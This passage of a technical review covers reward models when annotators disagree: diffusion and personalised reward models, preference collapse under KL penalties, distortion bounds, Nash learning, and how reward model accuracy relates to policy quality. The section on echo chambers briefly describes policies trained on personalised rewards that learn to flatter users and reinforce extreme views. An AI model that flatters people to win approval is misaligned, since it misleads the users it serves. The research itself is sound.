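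### Diffusion models and distributions of any shape

Human ratings often form separate clusters. In HelpSteer2, 24% of responses received both low and high helpfulness ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models*, published in September 2026, represents these clusters with a small diffusion network, the type of model that generates images by gradually removing noise.

During training, the system adds random noise to a known rating, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy rating and the response text by minimizing squared error. To score a new response, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps, which produces one sampled reward. It repeats this 32 times to approximate the distribution of rewards. If similar responses received ratings of 0 and 4, some samples end up near 0 and others near 4, depending on the starting noise.

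The method can also learn from preference pairs without ratings, by assigning the chosen response a reward of 0.5 and the rejected one −0.5 and adding a Bradley-Terry loss. This makes the predicted distribution harder to interpret. A mediocre response that is preferred to weak responses but not to strong ones would receive both targets, and so would a response that annotators disagree about.

The fairest accuracy comparison is with ArmoRM, which outputs single scores and uses the same training data and the same type of underlying language model. The diffusion model averages 66.2% across the benchmarks and ArmoRM 62.3%. Much of the difference comes from one benchmark, RMB, where the diffusion model scores 78.0% and ArmoRM 64.6%. On RewardBench 2, the diffusion model scores slightly lower than ArmoRM, 65.6% to 66.5%.

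This distributional model has no clear advantage in predicting human votes. On PPE Preference, the version trained on ratings scores 62.5% and the version trained on preference pairs scores 63.0%. FsfairX, the single-score reward model whose language model both versions reuse, scores 63.1%. Four other distributional models score between 52.3% and 62.4%. All of these models trail the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which also output single scores but were trained on far more data.

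The predicted distributions contain some information about disagreement. The researchers compared them with repeated HelpSteer2 ratings using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale from 0 to 4, the distance for helpfulness was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the diffusion model also did better than the baseline on this measure, but slightly worse on two others.

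The model predicted separate clusters for 55.5% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were more than one point apart, and for 37.6% of those whose ratings were closer. If the presence of separate clusters were used as a yes-or-no test for disagreement, that 37.6% would be false positives and the AUROC would be about 0.59, in the same range as that of Zhang and colleagues' distributional models.

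The distributions can also be used to decide when not to answer. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, leaving out the 30% of pairs whose reward distributions overlapped most raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%. An ordinary reward model can also abstain when its scores for the two responses are close, but the study does not test whether that works as well.

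## What does a reward model gain from knowing who the annotator is?

A reward model that is told who the annotator is can score the same response differently for different people, so differences of taste no longer limit its accuracy. The possible gain is large, and researchers have achieved much of it with simulated users, but they have found little or no gain on real preference data.

Suppose 60% of annotators belong to a group that prefers response A, 40% belong to a group that prefers response B, and each annotator follows their group 90% of the time. The share of all judgements that favour A is:

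0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

A reward model without information about the annotator can reach at most 58% accuracy, by always predicting A. A model given the annotator's group can predict A for one group and B for the other, which is right 90% of the time. The remaining 10% error comes from each annotator's own inconsistency, and no amount of information about the annotator would remove it.

The model can also infer an annotator's group from their earlier choices. If it has one earlier choice on a pair that divides the groups in the same way, its best prediction is that the annotator will take the same side again, which is right with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. With three such choices, the maximum accuracy rises to 88%. In practice, the earlier choices concern other prompts, and many of them are little help in predicting the next one.

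### How the designs work

The most direct design gives every annotator an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts to help predict that person's labels. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) does this for ratings of how toxic online comments are. Its model combines embeddings of the comment, the annotator and each demographic group the annotator belongs to, using a type of network developed for recommender systems. It predicts how that annotator would rate a comment nobody has rated yet.

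To use the model, a developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with other matching annotators and takes the median of the averages. Specifying a jury forces the developer to decide whose judgement counts. Juries designed by 18 online moderators had a far larger share of minority annotators than the dataset, and they changed 14% of the classifications.

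Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaced the stored embedding with one computed from a person's choices. An encoder network reads several pairs that the person has labelled and outputs a normal distribution over z, a short list of numbers that represents the person's tastes. The reward model takes a sample of z together with a new response and outputs a score. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average of:

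log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) − KL(distribution of z given the person's choices ‖ standard distribution)

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective, except that the scores now depend on z. The second keeps the distribution of z close to a standard one unless the person's choices justify moving away from it. The encoder calculates z from a new user's answers, so no retraining is needed. The system can also select the questions whose answers would reveal the most about z, which halved the number of questions needed in a simulated task.

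*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) places people and responses in the same space and assumes that people prefer responses closer to their own ideal point. Each person's ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose the only dimension is length and the prototypes are 50 and 300 words. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has an ideal length of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300 = 100 words, so they prefer an 80-word answer to a 200-word one. The real model learns the space, and its dimensions need not have such simple meanings. For a new person, it learns only the weights, and it can use the average of existing users' weights until that person has made some choices.

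A related design learns a small set of reward features that everyone shares and gives each person their own weights. In a method called LoRe, the reward for person u is:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 · f_1(x, y) + w_u2 · f_2(x, y) + … + w_uK · f_K(x, y)

Suppose the first feature measures detail and the second warmth. Response A scores 2 on detail and 0 on warmth, and response B scores 0 and 1. A person who weights detail at 0.7 and warmth at 0.3 prefers A, by 1.4 to 0.3. A person with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 prefers B, by 0.8 to 0.4.

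LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it needs a separate feature that rewards brevity to represent someone who dislikes detail. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights and splits each person's weights into a population average and a personal deviation. Setting the deviations to zero gives everyone the same reward model, which makes it easy to measure how much the deviations contribute.

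*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a person's choices without storing anything about the person. The transformer is given a list of the person's past choices followed by a new pair, and it predicts the next choice without any change to its parameters. The paper proves that a simplified transformer of this kind can remain biased for some people however many choices it is given, because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger and its fixed linear rule cannot correct for this levelling off.

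Their remedy is to add response times. In their model of decision-making, someone with a reward margin of 4 picks the better option 98% of the time, and someone with a margin of 8 almost always does. The two people's choices look much the same, but the second person decides nearly twice as fast. The proof shows a weakness of the linear rule, since an ordinary logistic regression on enough varied choices could recover a person's weights without timing data.

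| Design | Information about the annotator | What the model learns from everyone | What a new person must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury learning | Identity and demographic groups | How comments, groups and annotators interact | At least 20 ratings in the training data |
| Variational preference learning | A few past choices | The encoder and the reward model | 2 to 8 choices |
| PAL | Past choices | The space and the prototypes | Enough choices to fit the weights |
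| Shared reward features | Past choices | The features and the average weights | 5 to 50 choices in tests |
| In-context adaptation | Past choices, with response times if available | How to predict a choice from earlier ones | 4 to 16 choices in tests on people |

### Large gains on simulated users

Much of the early evidence for these designs came from simulated users whose preferences the researchers chose. Poddar and colleagues built simulated users from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response on four attributes. One user always chose the more helpful response, and another chose the more honest one. A four-user version used all four attributes. In a separate dataset about pets, two users had opposite preferences between two animals.

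| Simulated users | Underlying language model | One Bradley-Terry model | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, disagreeing about pets | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| Two, helpfulness or honesty | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Two, helpfulness or honesty | Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Four, one for each attribute | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The gains are large partly because the researchers removed the pairs on which all the users agreed. In the helpfulness-or-honesty test, the two users therefore preferred opposite responses in every pair, and a single model could do no better than chance. With four users, some of whom agreed on any given pair, the gain fell to 8 points. The results show that the encoder can find large, consistent differences of taste, but they don't measure how common such differences are.

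Eldagla and colleagues ran a similar check with 60 simulated users. A single set of weights for all users reached 52% accuracy, while separate weights for each user reached 91%.

### Small or no gains on real people

PRISM is the usual test with real users because it records who gave each rating. *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) combined PRISM data with Chatbot Arena votes to build a benchmark of about 850 people. It included only people with at least five preference pairs, prompts that a language model rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. These filters should have favoured personalised models.

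They also introduced their own method, in which a language model predicts which response a person preferred and writes an explanation. The system keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions. It uses these to write a short description of the person, called a persona, and picks some of the person's past choices as examples. A reward model or an AI judge then receives the persona and examples along with each new pair. The table shows accuracy for models with 8 billion parameters.

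| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| One Bradley-Terry model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Bradley-Terry with personas | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Bradley-Terry with personas and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The single Bradley-Terry model beats both earlier personalised designs by 6 to 13 points. However, the comparison unfairly favours the Bradley-Terry model, which was trained on the full, unfiltered datasets. For Chatbot Arena, this meant about 23,000 training examples, while the benchmark's own training split contains only 23 people.

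The last three rows are a fairer test because they differ only in the information about the user. Across three model sizes and both datasets, the better of the two persona versions changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Ryan and colleagues recommend the method mainly for AI judges not trained on the dataset. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, the method raised accuracy on PRISM from 54.4% to 57.8%, still below the 63.5% of a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Some of the judge's gain may come from the examples showing it what people in general prefer.

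A single reward model is also about as accurate for annotators who weren't in its training data. *PEBS* (2026) trained one model on 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others, and it matched 64.0% of their choices.

Eldagla and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a large gain, because their test isolates the personal part of the model. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, the five-country survey dataset whose responses were curated to differ in values. From Community Alignment they took 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each. Their full model was about 3 points more accurate than the pretrained Skywork reward model it started from, but all of that gain came from the shared weights, since setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. On both datasets, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights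 of another person picked at random.

The same study traces some earlier, more encouraging results to a formatting bug. LoRe's published code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, so the rejected responses reached the model with stray brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. Once the researchers fixed this, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. The LoRe team agreed in private correspondence that the bug had affected their reported figures.

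### Why real gains are small

One possible reason is that each person supplies too little data. According to *One Adapts to Any* (2026), 1,287 PRISM users remain after removing those with fewer than six dialogues, and they average only six each. Several pairs often come from the same conversation, so they reveal less about a person than the same number of pairs on separate topics would. With so few choices, a model can easily mistake a chance choice for a consistent preference. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal weights to five pairs from a new user, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the population's weights. With more pairs, personal weights no longer reduced accuracy, but they didn't improve it either.

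Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because personal weights didn't help on Community Alignment even for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each. The method can also detect differences in taste. When the researchers altered the PRISM data so that two groups had opposite preferences along one direction, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

But the planted preference was strong and lay along a single direction, while real preferences may be weaker or take a different form. The features also came from a reward model trained to predict preferences in general, and that training may have discarded details that matter only to some people. Eldagla and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from these features and datasets.

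Much of the disagreement in these datasets may also come from annotators' own inconsistency, which knowing the annotator can't remove. The contradictory scores that some PRISM participants gave to identical exchanges suggest this. Retests on the same pairs would show how much personalisation could help, since a model can't reliably predict choices that people wouldn't repeat.

Chen and colleagues argue that many preference datasets hide differences of taste because annotators must follow a strict rubric. *HelpSteer3-Preference* and similar datasets also exclude the judgements that disagree most.

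Sun, Xu and Wei found some support for in-context adaptation in data from 42 real people, who chose between pairs of snacks rather than chatbot answers. With 16 past choices from people unlike those in training, accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. The participants had already rated every food, so the model had much more information about their tastes than a chatbot developer usually has. Response times would also be harder to interpret for chatbot answers, because people may take longer simply to read longer answers.

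Telling a model a user's preferences may work better than having it infer them. Gemini-3-Flash was a near-perfect oracle on *Personalized RewardBench* when given each user's criteria. Those criteria also determined the right answers, so the result shows only that the model can apply criteria it is given.

### Why demographic labels explain little

Demographic information improves accuracy only when it changes which response the model predicts. In the 60/40 example, half the annotators might be under 40, with 70% of the younger half and 50% of the older half in the group that prefers A. Age then predicts taste, but 66% of younger people's judgements favour A and older people's split evenly, so the model can't do better than predicting A for everyone, and the ceiling stays at 58%. If the shares were 80% and 40%, the model would predict B for older people and the ceiling would rise to 66%, still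 below the 90% it could reach if it were given each person's group.

The toxicity ratings in *Jury Learning* show the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average error was 0.90 for a model with no information about the annotator, 0.81 for one that used only demographic groups, and 0.61 for one that also used individual identities. Demographic groups therefore account for less than a third of the improvement.

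Even the improvement from knowing who each annotator is may not carry over to preference pairs. Some people rate everything as more toxic than others do, and a model can reduce its error by learning how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each annotator made predictions far more accurate. In a comparison between two responses, this adjustment cancels out because it shifts both scores equally. The same caution applies to *PEARL* (2026), which treats the wide spread in PRISM users' average ratings as evidence of substantial disagreement. If one user always rated responses 20 points higher than another, both would still choose the same response every time.

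On PRISM, giving an AI judge demographic details raised accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model, more than personas and examples did, but slightly lowered it for a 70-billion-parameter model. Ryan and colleagues conclude that past choices are more useful than demographics, but this is true only of their two larger judges, not the smallest.

### Echo chambers and privacy

A more accurate personalised reward model isn't always better for the user. Someone who likes hearing that they are right will tend to choose responses that agree with them. A reward model that learns this will predict their choices better, and a policy trained on it will flatter them more. Ryan and colleagues warn about this and about reinforcing extreme views, a risk researchers have already studied in recommender systems.

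They suggest letting users read and correct what the system has inferred about them, and separately checking responses against ethical rules that apply to everyone. A written persona is easier to inspect than a list of numbers, but it may not describe the person very well. GPT-4o-mini compared personas written by a 70-billion-parameter model with what PRISM participants had said they wanted, and rated 56% of the personas a strong match. When the personas were paired with random participants, it still rated 46% to 47% a strong match.

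Another option is to personalise only how a response is written, such as its length or tone, and keep its factual content the same for everyone. This could still resolve many disagreements, because annotators often differ over verbosity. But a choice between two responses doesn't show whether the person preferred the content or the presentation, so a model meant to learn a stylistic preference could learn a political one. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Separate reward models for each person also require more compute and storage.

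Personalisation also raises a privacy problem, because developers have to keep each person's choices or a profile derived from them. Poddar and colleagues point out that their method needs only a few choices and no personal details, but people's choices between responses about religion or politics could reveal those details anyway. Developers can at least check whether the profiles are useful before keeping them, by setting the personal part of the model to zero and measuring how much accuracy falls. On PRISM and Community Alignment, they would have found no reason to keep the profiles.

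## What happens when a policy is optimised against one reward learned from divided annotators?

Optimising a policy against a single reward can make it almost always produce the kind of response that only a narrow majority of annotators preferred. In the worst case, the policy also delivers far less average utility than another policy could. More accurate reward models tend to produce better policies, but the relationship is weaker for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n.

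### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises:

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_start(y) )

The sums run over all possible responses y. To find the maximum, define a policy π* as:

π*(y) = π_start(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_start(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_start(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into:

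β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the best policy.

For two responses, Z cancels out of the odds:

π*(A) / π*(B) = ( π_start(A) / π_start(B) ) · e^(margin/β)

If 58% of annotators prefer A, a Bradley-Terry model learns a reward margin of ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. With equal starting probabilities and β at 1, the policy produces A 58% of the time, matching its share of the vote. With β at 0.1, the odds of 1.38 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, about 25 to 1, and the policy produces A 96% of the time.

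*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows how often the best policy produces A, again with equal starting probabilities.

| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 58% | 58% | 66% | 96% | Over 99.9999% |
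| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Only the ratio r/β matters, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. Rescaling rewards before training therefore changes how strongly the policy favours the majority.

Best-of-n also favours the majority, regardless of the size of the margin. If the policy produces A half the time and the reward model scores every A above every B, best-of-4 returns A unless all four samples are B. It therefore returns A 94% of the time, whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer A.

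A small β also magnifies errors in the reward model. If people are indifferent between two responses but the reward model scores one 0.3 higher, a policy with β = 0.1 produces that one 95% of the time. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that people like equally, where the policy may use the same one almost every time.

Whether such a strong preference for the majority's choice is bad depends on why annotators disagree. If the 42% who chose B did so by mistake, producing A nearly every time is right, and Slocum and colleagues accept that a small β can usefully filter out noise. If the 42% really prefer B, there is a trade-off. A policy that matches the vote gives a random user their preferred response 51% of the time, and setting β to 0.1 raises this to 57%. But for users who prefer B, it lowers the chance of getting B from 42% to 4%.

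### Evidence from trained models

The starting model can also make a popular response rare. If the starting model is 100 times as likely to write B as A, the policy with β at 0.1 produces A only 20% of the time, even though 58% of annotators prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for extreme cases in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the policy.

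They sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. Length may explain this, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a longer response is usually far less likely. However, these probabilities are for exact wordings, and a policy can word the same opinion in many ways, so a response's low probability doesn't show that the policy would rarely express that opinion.

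Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y). The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to e^(r(y)), which reproduces the Bradley-Terry shares regardless of the starting model's probabilities. To keep the output fluent, they apply this method only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model.

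The test measured how far the policy's preferences between two responses diverged from the reward model's. The new objective reduced the average KL divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. With β at 0.1, the version of Llama-2-7B that matched the reward model best also wrote longer responses, averaging 256 tokens compared with 131 under the standard penalty. Because the test compares the policy with its reward model and not with people, it doesn't measure errors already in the reward model.

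Slocum and colleagues studied direct preference optimization, which has the same best policy as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's preference data and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The model often gave the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient.

Their alternative splits the KL penalty into a bonus for variety, with weight α, and a penalty for responses that are unlikely under the starting model, with weight β. The best policy is then proportional to π_start(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α), so raising α while holding β fixed makes the output more varied. As the formula predicts, a higher α made the trained models' stories more varied and reduced their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions.

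The more varied model did 10% better than the standard one on the hardest problems in a set of grade-school mathematics questions, with 128 attempts at each, but the standard model did best on easy and medium problems. Quality also fell as α approached the value at which the output would match the vote, so Slocum and colleagues recommend an intermediate setting.

These experiments show that optimisation reduces variety, but annotators don't hold opposing views about a doctor's name. Xiao and colleagues cite more direct evidence from 2023, when researchers found that language models that are now old often gave the dominant opinion a probability of more than 99%.

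*Hidden Consensus*, the Malaysian study in which participants could accept several responses, gives an idea of what a collapsed policy would leave out. Responses A, B and C had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 of the 107 prompts. When Chua and colleagues kept only one winner per prompt, A won 57 times, B 36 and C 14. B had slightly more acceptances than A overall (220 against 212), so A's lead is probably due in large part to how ties were broken. The study did not train a model, but its results suggest that a policy that strongly favours one answer per prompt would drop many acceptable ones for arbitrary reasons.

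### How much average utility can a policy lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, a concept from the study of voting rules. They assume that each person assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses with probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( s · (u(A) − u(B)) )

The constant s sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. When s is 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 99.3% of the time. A policy is allowed if its KL divergence from the starting model stays below a set limit. Distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, measured in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method matches the best allowed policy in every population.

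Some loss is unavoidable, because vote shares can't reveal average utility. Suppose s is 5 and a prompt has a thousand possible responses. One of them, the special response, is worth 1 to 20% of people and nothing to the rest. Every other response is worth 0.1 to the remaining 80% and nothing to the 20%. The minority votes for the special response almost every time. The majority votes against it, but only 62% of the time, because it has little at stake. The special response therefore wins this share of its comparisons:

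0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 50%

All other pairs split evenly too. (A tiny change to the group sizes makes the first split exactly even.) If each person supplies one comparison, the data contains no clue about which response is special, so any method can only guess. It will nearly always choose a response with an average utility of 0.08 and miss the one with 0.20, a ratio of 2.5. Gölz and colleagues prove that with many possible responses no method can guarantee a distortion below:

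(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is 1.08 when s is 1, 2.5 when s is 5, and close to s/2 when s is large. Collecting several comparisons from each person could help in principle, because supporters of the special response would keep voting for it. But the limit still applies to standard RLHF, which ignores who cast each vote.

Without a KL limit, standard RLHF moves the policy to the response with the highest Borda count. The distortion is then at most the square of the unavoidable amount, so at most 6.4 when s is 5. For large s, the distortion is at least about s, which is twice the unavoidable amount.

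A KL limit can make the result much worse. In this example, which follows the structure of Gölz and colleagues' proof, s is again 5.

| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 97.5% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to 2.5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| Share of comparisons won against c | 3.0% | 3.1% | – |

If annotators compare a and b almost exclusively with c, the reward model scores b slightly above a. This does no harm if the policy can produce c. But if the starting model almost never writes c, the KL limit prevents the policy from moving to c, leaving only a and b. The policy then moves to b and delivers an average utility of 0.025 instead of 0.195, a ratio of 7.8. In direct comparisons between a and b, 71% of votes would have favoured a.

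Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with s, and can even be unlimited if some responses are compared mainly with particular other responses. Their exponential example depends on the responses in the comparison data differing from those the starting model generates, which can happen when developers reuse old preference data. It is an open question how large the loss can get when the responses do match.

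### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback estimates how often people prefer one response to another, instead of giving each response a score. It then looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other allowed policy. This policy is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win more comparisons than they lose.

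In the example above, the Nash policy would move to a, because a beats b directly. An equilibrium also exists when preferences form a cycle. For the three equal groups who rank responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the Nash policy without a KL limit produces each response a third of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the unavoidable amount, with or without a KL limit. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1:

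σ( s · (u − v) ) − 1/2 ≤ s · (L · u − ℓ · v)

Here L is 1/4, the steepest slope of the logistic curve, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and s, which is (σ(s) − 1/2)/s. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility, so the left side is at least zero on average. The right side must then be at least zero too, which means:

best average utility / Nash policy's average utility ≤ L / ℓ

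When s is 5, ℓ is 0.099 and the ratio is 2.5, which equals the unavoidable distortion. If the logistic curve were a straight line, L and ℓ would be equal and no utility would be lost.

A guarantee about average utility doesn't protect minorities. For example, if 58% of people prefer A to B and there is no KL limit, the Nash policy always produces A.

Distortion also measures the worst case, so a bound of 2.5 does not mean that typical policies lose 60% of the achievable utility. The ratio depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If every response in the thousand-response example were worth 1 more to everyone, the policy would still lose 0.12, but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.11. Comparison data can identify only differences in utility, so collecting more of it cannot determine which ratio is correct.

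### Guarantees for every group

A policy that does well on average can still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to any list of groups chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. The method keeps one policy per group. Someone who belongs to several groups receives a weighted mixture of those groups' policies, and each comparison that person makes updates all of those policies.

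With enough data, every group's distortion stays within the bound that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the results on other people. The six groups included people of a certain age, people with coffee expertise and people with children. In a parallel test, an AI model played the role of sixteen different people and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group.

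| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, each option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, Nash learning raised the average utility of the whole population but served its worst-off group less well than an even mixture would have. All the figures for trained methods are still low, even though the simulated choices followed the ratings exactly, which corresponds to an infinite s and an infinite worst-case bound. With s at 4, Nash learning's figure for the coffees was 1.27, compared with a bound of 2.07. The figures may be low partly because the experiment's KL limit kept every policy fairly close to an even mixture, which left less room for a bad choice.

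Neither test trained a language model. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved sample of ratings, partly because those groups' tastes differed from the average. Groups that developers can observe may be less useful for predicting what people want from a chatbot, since personal information has improved predictions only slightly on PRISM and Community Alignment.

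### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Early studies found a loose connection between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained against it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) optimised a Llama-3 model against different reward models and found that higher accuracy on RewardBench generally went with better policies. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of very different quality, especially with PPO. The PPE paper, from the same year, found that of the measures it tested, accuracy best predicted policy quality, which is compatible with a loose connection.

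*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of best-of-n, in which 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and instruction following. The models' scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave similar results. Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they had been built from a different language model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a top-ranked one, instead of using the published model. Most of these tasks have answers that can be checked, so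 the results provide little evidence about prompts on which people disagree.

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the test pairs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' ratings, while accuracy on another benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* also reports that its scores track policy quality better than those of other benchmarks.

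*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the resulting policies, compared with 0.95 for a stricter measure that also takes the reasoning into account. The low figure is weak evidence against accuracy as a measure, because all the models scored between 73% and 76%, and accuracy can't predict much when it hardly varies.

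Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a theoretical reason for the loose connection. Besides accuracy, reinforcement learning needs reward variance: the scores must differ enough among the responses the policy is likely to write. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, the policy improves very slowly. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer.

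A very inaccurate reward model can even train a policy better than a more accurate one. Suppose a reward model scores the best of 100 responses far above the rest but ranks the other 99 in reverse order. It ranks only the pairs that include the best response correctly, so its accuracy is 2%, but it still moves the policy towards that response. Some of Razin and colleagues' proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, but they also ran experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that a learned reward with higher variance could produce a better policy than the true reward did. Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work badly for another.

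Disagreement among annotators reduces reward variance even when the ranking of responses stays the same. If 80% of annotators prefer a response, the reward margin is 1.39. If random mistakes lower that share to 62%, the margin falls to 0.49, and its square, which determines the variance, falls to an eighth of its earlier value. Developers often rescale rewards, which would cancel a reduction that affected all prompts equally. But if annotators are more divided on some prompts than on others, the policy should still learn more slowly from the prompts that divide them more.

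### What the accuracy ceiling means for the policy

A reward model can rank every pair of responses as the majority of annotators does and still match only some of their labels. If every pair splits 58/42, such a model reaches the accuracy ceiling at 58%, and a policy optimised against it can produce the majority's favourite almost every time. If the 42% were mistakes, everyone gets the response they prefer. If they were differences of taste, the ceiling also applies to the policy, because a policy that ignores who is asking can give at most 58% of people their preferred response.

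Contested pairs also make ranking errors look small. If a share m of annotators prefers the more popular response in every pair, and the reward model ranks a fraction ε of pairs wrongly, then:

accuracy = m − ε · (2m − 1)

On pairs that split 70/30, a reward model with 66% accuracy is only 4 points below the ceiling, but it ranks 10% of pairs wrongly. On 58/42 pairs, each point below the ceiling means that about 6% of pairs are ranked wrongly. Two reward models with almost the same accuracy on contested data can therefore differ considerably in how well they rank responses, which may be another reason accuracy predicts policy quality poorly.

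Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, work out how much these ranking errors matter for best-of-n. They assume that a true ranking exists and measure ε on pairs of responses from the starting model. They then compare best-of-n with a better policy, by how often each one's responses beat the starting model's. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n falls short by at most:

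n · ε · log(1/ε) + coverage gap

The first term grows with n because best-of-n can make a response, including one the reward model overrates, up to n times as likely as under the starting model. The coverage gap shrinks with n because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The best n balances the two, and no other method that only samples and scores responses can guarantee a much better result. The guarantee is useful only when ranking errors are rare, since with 10% of pairs ranked wrongly, the first term passes 100% at about five samples.

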